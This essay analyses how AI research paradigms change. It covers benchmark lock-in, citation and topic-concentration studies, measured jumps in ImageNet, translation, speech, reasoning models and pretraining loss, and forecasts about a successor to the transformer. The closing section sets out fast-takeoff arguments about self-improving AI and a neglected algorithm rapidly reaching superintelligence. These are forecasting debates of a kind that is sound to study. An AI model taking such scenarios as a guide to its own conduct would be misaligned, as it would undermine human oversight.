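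For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) interviewed 45 people, including the US officials who brought benchmarks into AI and researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They also used keywords to count how many of 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues, published between 1993 and 2018, covered each of five approaches to AI. They argue that benchmarks first opened the field to any method that scored well and later concentrated it on deep learning.

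By one account, AI researchers had no agreed way to settle disputes before the mid-1980s. The defence agency DARPA gave a few laboratories large grants with few conditions, and its managers judged progress partly by how confident speakers seemed in front of rivals. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods.

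The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year it won decisively against more teams. The contest was open to these methods even though many experts disliked them. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's model, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

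Several approaches became popular in turn over the next 25 years. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular around 1990, support vector machines from the mid-1990s, and more flexible Bayesian models in the 2000s. All of them were reasonably accurate on the small datasets of the time.

After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while the number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly flat. Koch and Peterson attribute the shift to data and hardware, since the other methods could not make the same use of GPUs and large datasets. Benchmarks then reinforced the shift, because the safest way to set a record was to slightly improve the current best system. Company funding also reinforced it. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

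The interviewees already knew which systems had won, and some had built them. Paper counts don't depend on memory, but they are easy to misread. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 5,000 while work on alternatives stays at 600, the alternatives' share falls from 60% to 12%, even though as many people as ever are working on them. The number of people probably matters more for discovering new techniques, but the share matters more for beating the established method, because everyone else is tuning that method and adding to its advantage.

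### Whether benchmarks protect incumbents

Bourlard complained in the 1990s that judging speech research by error rates suppressed new ideas. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues extend that worry to machine learning as a whole in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). They add that some tricks behind a leading score work only on that test, and that reviewers ask for results on the standard tests whether or not those tests suit the method.

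The choice of tests can also favour one design. Most papers on new language models used GLUE, a set of eight language tests. Seven of them require a model to judge how two or more pieces of text relate to each other, which suits a transformer because it can compare every word of one text with every word of the other.

Dehghani and colleagues tested how much the choice of tests affects which model ranks first. They took the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests, and compared the models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tests. Six different models came first, depending on the combination. On another benchmark, which compares eleven efficient versions of the transformer, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five individual tests they list.

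Most of these models are closely related and have similar scores, so small changes to the test easily change their ranking. No plausible choice of photographs would have reversed AlexNet's ten-point lead in 2012. The lottery is a serious problem for a challenger slightly better than the incumbent, but much less so for one that is far better.

Both accounts can be right, because any method can earn credit on a benchmark, but only by beating the record. This led researchers to replace hand-written rules in speech recognition in the 1980s and hand-designed image features in 2012. It also discouraged work on neural speech recognisers after they lost the 1998 broadcast news contest. Whether researchers adopt or abandon a new method depends on how much less tuning it has had than the established one when it is introduced.

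Two comparisons would help to decide which effect is usually stronger, and the first is between new and old benchmarks. If tuning protects established methods, new methods should win first on tests that nobody has had time to tune for. Some evidence fits this. The hidden Markov model won the first speech contest, and neural networks won a new traffic-sign contest in 2011 and the ImageNet contest in its third year. Neural networks didn't win the translation contest, which dated from 2005, until 2016. But ImageNet also had far more data than older tests, which may be the real reason neural networks won there. R-CNN beat the record on PASCAL, an old test, by a wide margin after training on ImageNet.

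The other comparison is between fields with and without standard tests. Dehghani and colleagues note that researchers in recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products) have more freedom to choose their own tests. If standard benchmarks slowed the adoption of neural networks, researchers should have adopted them earlier in recommender systems than in computer vision. Neither Dehghani's group nor Koch and Peterson check this, and the result would be hard to interpret, because researchers who choose their own tests can also choose ones that make a weak new method look good.

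The effect of benchmarks also depends on what would replace them. Reviewers for the leading vision conference rejected a neural network paper from LeCun's group a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, a result that was hard to dispute. Compared with leaving reviewers to judge which methods were better, benchmarks probably helped neural networks more than they hurt them.

### Who changed direction after 2012

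Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They tracked these people's papers at the same conferences until 2022. For each researcher and year they computed three numbers:

- productivity, the number of papers that year;
- impact, the average citation rank of those papers among all papers at the same conference that year, from 0 to 100;
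- persistence, the similarity between the text of that year's papers and the researcher's earlier ones, also from 0 to 100.

They then compared each researcher with their own average, adjusting for the year and the number and standing of co-authors. Before 2013, persistence had almost no relation to impact. Afterwards, a researcher whose work was 10 points more similar to their earlier work ranked about 1.8 points lower in citations. The same increase in similarity was associated with roughly 0.3 more papers a year. Many people would consider slightly less recognition per paper a reasonable trade for more papers. The model explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank.

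Bao and Li conclude that previously successful researchers and old teams adapted more slowly. Among successful researchers, this holds mainly for prolific ones. Each extra paper in one year was associated with about 3 points more persistence in the next, whereas moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in citations was associated with less than 1 point more. Teams whose members had often written together also changed less, and their papers were cited less. But Bao and Li estimated these patterns over all 20 years together, so they can't tell whether these researchers and teams were especially slow to respond to deep learning or always change slowly.

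Researchers with a high citation rank one year also tended to have a lower one the next. Bao and Li read this as influence passing to new people, but some of the drop must be arithmetic. The average researcher in this part of the study has only about four years of data, and if one of those years is unusually good, the others will on average be below that researcher's mean.

Researchers whose new work overlapped by 25–50% with their old work gained the most in citation rank. This finding comes from plotted averages without the controls described above. The average overlap was 41%, so the successful "partial pivot" was about as large as the change a typical researcher made.

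The measure of persistence is also indirect. A neural network specialist who kept using the same methods after 2012 counts as persistent, and a statistician who switched from one statistical method to another counts as adaptive. Researchers drop out of the data when the two conferences stop accepting their papers, and the analysis of persistence covers only about 2,800 of the original 5,359 researchers. If many of the others dropped out because they did not adapt, the true penalty was larger than 1.8 points.

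In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference for deep learning. Bao and Li extracted the most distinctive words from abstracts at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and found that the latter two grew steadily more like ICLR over the following decade. ImageNet teams had switched to neural networks within a year, but NeurIPS and ICML cover many problems on which neural networks were not yet the best method. Bao and Li can't tell whether reviewers became more welcoming or authors sent in different papers, because they had no record of rejected submissions.

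### Star scientists in the life sciences

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in biomedicine. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They used a program that groups articles by topic to find 3,076 narrow subfields in which the scientists had recently worked, and compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

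The two groups grew at about the same rate until the deaths. Afterwards, the star's former co-authors published less in the subfield, while everyone else published more. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues estimate the increase from non-collaborators at 8.6% on average. The additional articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and they came mainly from people new to the subfield, who drew on different earlier work.

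Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars had not usually kept them out by controlling grants or journals, and fewer than 1% of the stars sat on a panel that reviews applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder. Entry was weaker where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals, or where the subfield had settled on a narrow set of techniques.

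This is better evidence of cause than any available for machine learning, because some subfields lose a leading scientist while otherwise similar ones do not. It suggests that people can hold a field back without intending to. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure. They also studied ordinary research within a settled framework, and they note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. They suggest that scientists have too much to lose by ignoring a revolution. The vision teams that moved to neural networks within a year of AlexNet fit that explanation, but the preceding decades, when few people wanted to work on an unfashionable method, look more like the situation in a subfield whose star scientist is still alive.

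### Concentration since the transformer

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), Lu, Bao and colleagues argue that the narrowing has become much worse. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, and measured how unevenly attention was spread over those words each year.

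They use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every word gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single word gets nearly all of it. If four words had 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the attention, the coefficient would be 0.25. With shares of 6%, 18%, 30% and 46%, it would be 0.33.

Attention changed by about that much. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, and AlexNet's victory in 2012 had no visible effect on it. After Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, it rose to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%.

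The flat part of the curve covers the 1990s and 2000s, when research attention was evenly spread but most of the field was neglecting neural networks. Variety across computer science as a whole didn't keep researchers from neglecting the alternative that turned out to matter.

Lu and colleagues also sorted 3.7 million authors into AI, systems and theory by what they mostly published each year, and counted 918,862 switches between these areas since 1990. Of these, 53.8% ended in AI. Even if as many switches had gone out of AI as into it, this share could have been as high as 50%, so it shows only that switches into AI outnumbered switches out by at least about 70,000.

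They describe the typical person moving into AI as mid-career, with the probability of moving peaking at age 31.8. However, their regression counts age from a researcher's first publication, so the peak comes after more than thirty years of publishing. On that reading, senior researchers were the most willing to move, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they resist new methods.

Their most ambitious claim is that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one needs. They count a noun as an active idea once at least ten papers use it in two successive years, and as dead after three years below that level. New ideas surged after each breakthrough, then declined. They then fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the number of active ideas in each period. The number ended slightly below the curve's ceiling after AlexNet and far below it after the transformer.

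This part of the evidence is weak. The fitted curve has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, supplies only about six yearly values, so the curve could fit almost any path. Lu and colleagues concede that there are too few data since 2022 for a firm conclusion. They report the same cycle in structural biology, where the breakthrough was AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein shapes. But AlphaFold is an awkward example of a breakthrough that uses up variety, because it revived topics that had almost died out.

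Conferences have received far more submissions, and several, including ICLR and ICML, now expect people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, and found that accepted papers drifted towards the tastes of those five. They present the simulation as an illustration, and its settings weight a reviewer's taste 7.5 times as heavily as a paper's quality, so some drift of this kind was almost inevitable.

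### The case for convergence

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* summarises a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues of about 100,000 AI papers. The study found that the range of topics widened from the late 2000s, stalled in the mid-2010s and then began to shrink, even as the number of papers grew rapidly. Companies' research was narrower than universities' and attracted more citations. The essay also raises an objection to its own argument: a field that has found a productive method should put most of its effort into it, since this might save researchers from wasting effort on dead ends. It acknowledges that the study does little to show what the lost variety would have been worth.

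Lu and colleagues answer that a field can work hard on its current method and still keep enough variety to build a successor. They would protect many neglected ideas, because nobody can tell in advance which will matter. This is a sensible precaution, but they don't estimate what resources it would take or how much it would help.

The best argument for the other side comes from their own history. They count large language models as the third great breakthrough, after AlexNet and the transformer. Those models are mostly transformers, and they arrived within about five years of when research attention began to narrow. The transformer grew out of neural translation, which was already the dominant approach to machine translation. Of the three, only AlexNet came from a method that most of its field had neglected.

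Which side is right therefore depends on where the next successor will come from. Concentration should bring it sooner if it is a modification of the transformer, but could delay it if it is a method that hardly anyone is working on, and that delay could make the eventual jump larger.

### Citations, capability and the missing control group

None of these studies measures what AI systems can do. Citation rank is relative, so when some papers move up, others must move down. If an entire field rushed into a useless method, early adopters would still gain rank and those who stayed out would lose it. Bao and Li's 1.8 points reflect what the community rewarded after 2012. We know deep learning deserved the reward because error rates fell on fixed tests.

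Counts of words and papers have a similar problem. A field may use fewer distinct terms because it is neglecting good ideas or because it has discarded bad ones, and the Gini coefficient rises in both cases.

The lack of a control group is harder to fix. To measure how much lock-in slowed progress, researchers would want two similar fields with the same computers and data, only one of which had invested heavily in an older method. Azoulay and colleagues had tens of thousands of comparison subfields, but AlexNet reached all of machine learning at once. Speech, translation and vision are not independent trials either, because all three had strong established methods and depended on the arrival of the same GPUs. Some of the same people, including Hinton and Sutskever, also helped bring neural networks to more than one of these fields.

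## How abrupt the changes were when measured

Benchmark scores, unlike counts of papers, can show how abrupt each change was. Whether a top-5 error of 16.4% was a leap depends on how fast scores were already improving, and AI Impacts has a procedure for working that out.

### Counting a jump in years

The procedure, as AI Impacts (2019) set it out, starts from a field's record results and their dates. A researcher decides what shape the trend has, rescales the numbers if necessary so that it becomes a straight line, and takes the average yearly gain between the first and last records as the past rate. Then, for each new record:

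years ahead of trend = (gain since the last record ÷ past rate) − years since the last record

Because the measure subtracts the time since the previous record, catching up to the earlier trend does not count as a jump. If a record stands still for a century and then rises by as much as a century normally brings, the measured jump is zero years. AI Impacts counts jumps of ten years or more as discontinuities, and calls one "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly departs from it.

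*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 technological trends (37 by the count at the top of the post). Ten events clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its previous rate, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Five more clearly advanced a trend by between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of trend, but the earlier data were too short or noisy for that to be remarkable.

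About a third of the trends contained at least one clear century-sized jump. That is an upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have them. About 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

Two of Grace's cases suggest that a jump can be large without anyone having neglected the method behind it. Before 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Planes were improving much faster than ships, but none could fly far enough to cross. The first one that could was about four times as fast as the record liner, which put it 351 years ahead of trend in AI Impacts' series for military payloads. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range to cross at its top speed, it would have been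 only about six years ahead. The jump was large because planes improved quickly for 16 years before one could make the crossing. ImageNet may have removed a similar barrier in vision, since large networks could not perform well on ordinary photographs until someone had labelled enough of them.

The second case is the transatlantic cable. The first one failed after about a month in 1858, and the next working cable came in 1866. Grace attributes most of the delay to lack of support, so this looks like real neglect. The delay hardly changed the size of the jump, though, because a telegraph was as far ahead of a steamship in 1858 as in 1866. Delay enlarges a jump only if the neglected method would have kept getting better in the meantime, as learning algorithms do when computers get cheaper.

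Grace also noticed that discontinuities tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### Image classification

*Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the winning top-5 error in the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, as 28.2%. Russakovsky and colleagues list 25.8% for 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012. The error therefore fell 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet and 9.4 points with AlexNet. At the earlier rate, which is based on a single year's change, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, which put AlexNet 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

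A straight-line trend is a questionable way to describe error rates, because going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation for the logarithm of the error and for its reciprocal.

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage wrong | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
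| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of the error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 5.7 |

All three figures are well below ten years. The version of AlexNet trained on extra pictures, which had an error of 15.3%, would have been between 3.4 and 7.1 years ahead, which is also below ten.

The verdict is fragile for a different reason. Two contests give only one interval, which is too little to tell whether 2.4 points was a typical yearly improvement. If the Xerox team had won in 2011 with 27.3% error instead of 25.8%, AlexNet's result would have been 11 years ahead of trend even on the raw percentages, and so a discontinuity. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

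AI Impacts' method leaves out the evidence from 2012. No system with hand-designed features beat the 2011 record that year, so the established method's error rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points in two years, or 1.2 a year. At that rate it would have needed 7.8 more years to reach 16.4%. Extrapolating the logarithm of the error rate instead gives 10.2 years, and extrapolating the reciprocal gives 13.5.

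AI Impacts' number measures how surprised a forecaster who knew only the 2010 and 2011 results should have been. The other number measures how far the new method had got ahead of the old one, which is closer to what a theory of lock-in predicts. It is also less reliable, because the organisers changed some of the categories between 2011 and 2012, and a single bad year for the old method changes it a lot.

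Whichever number is used, AlexNet's gain soon stopped looking unusual, because the next three ImageNet winners improved on the record at a similar pace. This fits Grace's observation about changes in speed.

### Machine translation

Edinburgh's English-to-German systems make a better series, because Rico Sennrich scored all of them on the same test. The best systems of 2013, 2014 and 2015 were all statistical and had BLEU scores of 20.3, 20.9 and 22.0, an average gain of 0.85 points a year. The neural system reached 24.7 in 2016. That gain of 2.7 points would have taken 3.2 years at the earlier rate but took one, so the neural system was 2.2 years ahead of the trend.

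That is a small jump, and other reasonable choices give different answers:

| Earlier trend | Points gained per year | Neural system's lead over it, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-based systems, 2013–2015 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Best system of each year, 2013–2015 | 0.85 | 2.2 |
| Best statistical system, 2013–2016, compared in 2016 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Phrase-based systems, 2013–2015 | 0.25 | 14.6 |

The second and third rows are the fairest because they follow the best results of the old approach. In those rows, the jump is two to four years. The two corresponding measurements of AlexNet gave 2.9 and 7.8 years on raw percentages, so the change in vision was larger on either comparison.

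The last row shows how abrupt the change would have looked to someone who followed only the most widely used kind of system. That jump would make neural translation a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, although the neural score is the same in every row.

### Speech recognition

Switchboard has no yearly ranking like ImageNet's for the years just before 2011. Groups published results at irregular times, using different amounts of training speech and test-time processing. These results don't form a single earlier trend, so the most one can do is try fitting several possible ones.

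In a well-known comparison, a deep network cut the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% on the same 309 hours of training speech. If Gaussian systems had been removing 10% of their errors each year, that gain equaled 3.7 years of progress. It equaled 7.7 years at 5% a year and 19 years at 2%.

Nobody knows which of these rates is right for the 2000s, but the lower ones seem more likely because Wegmann and Gillick remarked in 2010 that the gains had slowed and might have ended. A lower rate would make the jump large.

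The jump disappears, however, if we compare the network with the same researchers' best Gaussian system, which had an error rate of 18.6%. The network needed far less training speech, but the error rate doesn't reflect that. For speech, the method therefore gives a jump of anywhere from zero to about two decades, and picking a number from the middle would be a mistake.

### Dividing by almost nothing

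The size of a jump is the gain divided by the past rate of progress, so when that rate is close to zero, even a small gain counts as a huge jump. This problem affects the low rates in speech and the phrase-based row in translation. Any field that has gotten most of what it can from an old method will have a past rate close to zero.

Lock-in can therefore enlarge the measured jump in two ways. The neglected method gets better while nobody is testing it, which increases the gain. The established method runs out of improvements, which lowers the yearly rate that the gain is measured against. The earlier formula linking delay to jump size included only the first effect, because it assumed that the established method kept improving steadily. In that example, a field that switched five years late saw its error fall from 10% to 5%, worth five years at the established method's usual pace of 13% fewer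 errors a year. If that pace had slowed to 7% a year by then, the same fall would have counted as ten years, just enough for a moderate discontinuity, even though the new method was no better.

There is a good argument that measuring a jump in years of previous progress isn't a distortion. If the old method had stalled, people who stuck with it really would have waited ten years for the same gain. But a large number of years can describe a modest gain in what machines can do. Neural translation's 14.6-year jump, for example, was a gain of 3.9 BLEU points.

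Subtracting the years that passed gives some protection, but the result still depends heavily on which scores we keep. Phrase-based systems scored 20.3, 20.9 and 20.8 in the three years before the switch. If we keep only the records, as AI Impacts often does, we drop the 2015 score, the past rate is 0.6 points a year, and the neural system is 4.3 years ahead. If we keep the 2015 score, which is only 0.1 points below the previous year's, the rate falls to 0.25 points a year and the lead more than triples to 14.6 years.

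How abrupt a change appears depends as much on the choice of test as on the arithmetic. Grace found about 4.6 discontinuities per trend in product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in all other metrics. Features that were desirable but not the main purpose of an activity jumped more often than measures of that purpose. A narrow benchmark may be closer to such a feature than to a measure of the main purpose.

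Measuring how abrupt a change was also depends on how long the test has existed. The winning score in ImageNet's object detection contest nearly doubled between 2013 and 2014. AI Impacts' method divides a jump by the earlier rate of progress. It can't measure this jump because the contest began in 2013, so there is no earlier rate.

### The arrival of reasoning models

Since 2024, researchers have reported two breaks in the trend for language models. Neither came after researchers had neglected a rival method for twenty years, so they make a useful comparison.

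The first change came with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in the trends of four measures of capability. For each one, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test.

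Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fitted best overall on three of the four measures: a general index built from many benchmarks, an index of mathematics problems, and the length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reasoning models' line started higher and was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

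WeirdML, the exception, allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not concentrated on. The other measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Someone who followed only WeirdML would have seen no break in 2024, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML scores, too few to rule one out.

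It is clearer that a break occurred than when it occurred or how large it was. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the general index to April 2024, some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and a 40% acceleration in METR's measure to October. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, it found the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks.

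A 90% acceleration moves the record 0.9 years further ahead of the old trend each year, so after two years it is 1.8 years ahead. By AI Impacts' count, that lead is smaller than AlexNet's jump, and no single model accounts for most of it.

The 2024 acceleration may be one of several separate breaks, each at a different company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, separates the general index by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and the apparent industry trend follows whichever company was ahead at the time. The data for single companies are sparse, so this reading is plausible but not established.

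### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The second break is in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in prediction drives most other progress in AI, and published OpenAI's record of its progress in prediction. The record uses log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

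Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. Nine months at the new rate equals 5.3 years at the old one, so by November 2026 OpenAI was about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend, a jump in the same range as AlexNet's.

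But this method exaggerates acceleration when the old trend is nearly flat, as it was here. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The exception was the larger GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Starting the fit at GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 would probably have made the first line even flatter and the acceleration look greater than sevenfold.

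The best explanation so far for the flat period comes from gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong. In *gw's Shortform*, gw argues that OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. gw treats this explanation as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim it is certain.

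If gw is right, this is a late switch on a small scale, within one company and one method. Effort went elsewhere while the achievable score kept improving unmeasured, and the first successful attempt landed well beyond the old trend line. Part of the sevenfold acceleration would then be catch-up and should fade. Cotra and Denain's fit cannot distinguish a temporary catch-up from a lasting new pace, because only nine months of data follow the break.

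The measurements rely on OpenAI's own code as test text, and OpenAI concedes that there is not much of it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase doubts but does not rule out. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

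### Did either break need a new paradigm?

Reasoning models are almost certainly not a new paradigm in the sense used here, which is a replacement for the general method a field shares. They are still transformers, pretrained in the usual way and then trained further. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the general index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, does use the term "reasoning paradigm" for companies spending compute on improving models they have already pretrained. But this added a stage to the existing method, and the old tools, chips and pretrained models all remained useful, whereas neural translation made phrase tables obsolete.

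The second case is harder to judge because OpenAI has not published how it trained its 2026 models. gw's explanation does not require a new paradigm, and no public evidence suggests there was one.

The pair also shows how much the breaks a forecaster sees depend on the choice of metric. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Anyone who tracked OpenAI's loss in 2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, while it was accelerating on mathematics and programming tests.

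A sudden jump equal to a few years of progress is weak evidence that a paradigm has changed. Replacing hand-designed features produced a jump of that size, but fixing one company's pretraining seems to have done so too.

### Whether the longest delay gave the largest jump

Vision took the longest to get from first demonstration to parity, 23 years, and had a larger jump than translation, which took 18. That is the order one would expect if delay makes jumps bigger. Speech took 20 years, but its jump can't be ranked against the other two.

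The agreement disappears if we count only the delay that more effort would have prevented. By the earlier estimates, neglect delayed speech by one to eight years, translation by one to four, and vision by only one or two. Vision, which had the clearest jump, was then probably the field that neglected neural networks least. Counting the late arrival of ImageNet as neglect could restore the agreement, but whether the field was to blame for the missing dataset is a matter of judgement. More likely, vision jumped because it got suitable GPUs and a dataset of a million pictures within a few years of each other, and both helped neural networks far more than they helped the older systems.

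Three cases are too few to show whether longer delays go with larger jumps, even with perfect measurements. If delay and jump size were unrelated, the field with the longest delay would still have the largest jump one time in three, and all three fields would fall in the predicted order one time in six. Because speech has not been placed in the order, only two fields can be compared, and they would match the theory half the time by chance. A perfect ordering would need at least four fields to make chance an unlikely explanation (one in 24). The fields would also have to be independent, but these three were all waiting for the same GPUs.

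## Forecasts: what the past changes imply for a successor to the transformer

The past changes of method in speech, translation and vision are too few to give a base rate for the next one, so people who forecast a successor to the transformer argue mostly from general principles. They disagree most about whether a much better method could stay neglected while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

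### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, gives a short version of the case for smooth progress. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At present it takes about 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His argument has three premises:

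1. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best version.
2. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact.
3. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, so someone will build the worse version soon after it becomes possible.

If all three hold, people will see and use weaker systems before the strongest ones arrive. Christiano thinks the history of technology supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

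Lock-in casts doubt on the third premise, that many people are working on each promising method. A crowded field can still have almost no one working on a particular method. In 2000, for example, many people were working on speech recognition, but very few were using neural networks.

Christiano addressed part of this problem in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI would advance in small steps or suddenly (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He agreed that neglected things are easier to improve, but expected such heavy spending on all the relevant technologies that little would stay neglected. He attributed the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to earlier neglect, since individual programmers had set the previous records before a large laboratory joined in. He thought even that jump was worth only a few years of progress.

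Christiano also raised the crossing-curves case, in which a new competitor improves faster than the established method. There is a big jump if people adopt the competitor late, but he bet that they would adopt it early, while it was still slightly worse, which would avoid the jump.

The three histories give mixed support to the expectation that a new method will narrowly lose to the established one before beating it. Translation roughly fit this pattern, since the first purely neural contest entry lost in 2015 and neural systems won most of the contest a year later. ImageNet did not, because the first large convolutional network won by ten points and nobody had entered a slightly worse one the year before. In speech recognition, whether the pattern held depends on which Gaussian system one compares the neural network with.

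### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky mainly attacked the second premise. He argued that a small difference in a technology can make a huge difference to what it does. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom causes some average number of others to split. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction in which that number is 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while one in which it is 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

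Yudkowsky's main biological example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are closely related, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skills such as scientific research, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a small change in design can produce a very general ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

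Yudkowsky's best example from machine learning was a system that works only after somebody tells its builders about one missing technique. Christiano said this happens all the time in individual projects but not at the front of a field, where people have already found the easy improvements. The re-run of a 2003 language model suggests that both are right. A 16-layer network did far worse than a small old model without one technique and far better with it. But a field's record jumps only if no other group has already found that technique, so the chance of a jump depends on how many people are working on the method.

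Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree on a bet. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out weak and improve steadily. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if they stagnated for five years, or if they leapt forward within two. Coding assistants have since improved over many releases, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, which is closer to what Christiano expected. But Yudkowsky's main claim concerns AI that can rapidly improve itself, so the record of coding products is only a weak test of that claim.

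### Byrnes on a neglected approach

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes how lock-in could end in a jump far larger than any in the three histories. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed like the brain, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Language models will never become superintelligent, however much their developers add to them.
2. A much better learning algorithm exists, because the human brain uses one. It must be fairly simple, since the instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and it is general enough for farming, science and running companies.
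3. A computer could run this algorithm cheaply. Byrnes guesses that training would need about one gaming GPU and a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022.
4. Once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research.

Byrnes states the first and third premises without defending them in the essay. The third makes the delay harder to explain, because hardware accounted for at least half of the delay in speech, translation and vision. If compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, it passed Byrnes's threshold around 2017, and the delay since then would be entirely due to missing know-how or neglect.

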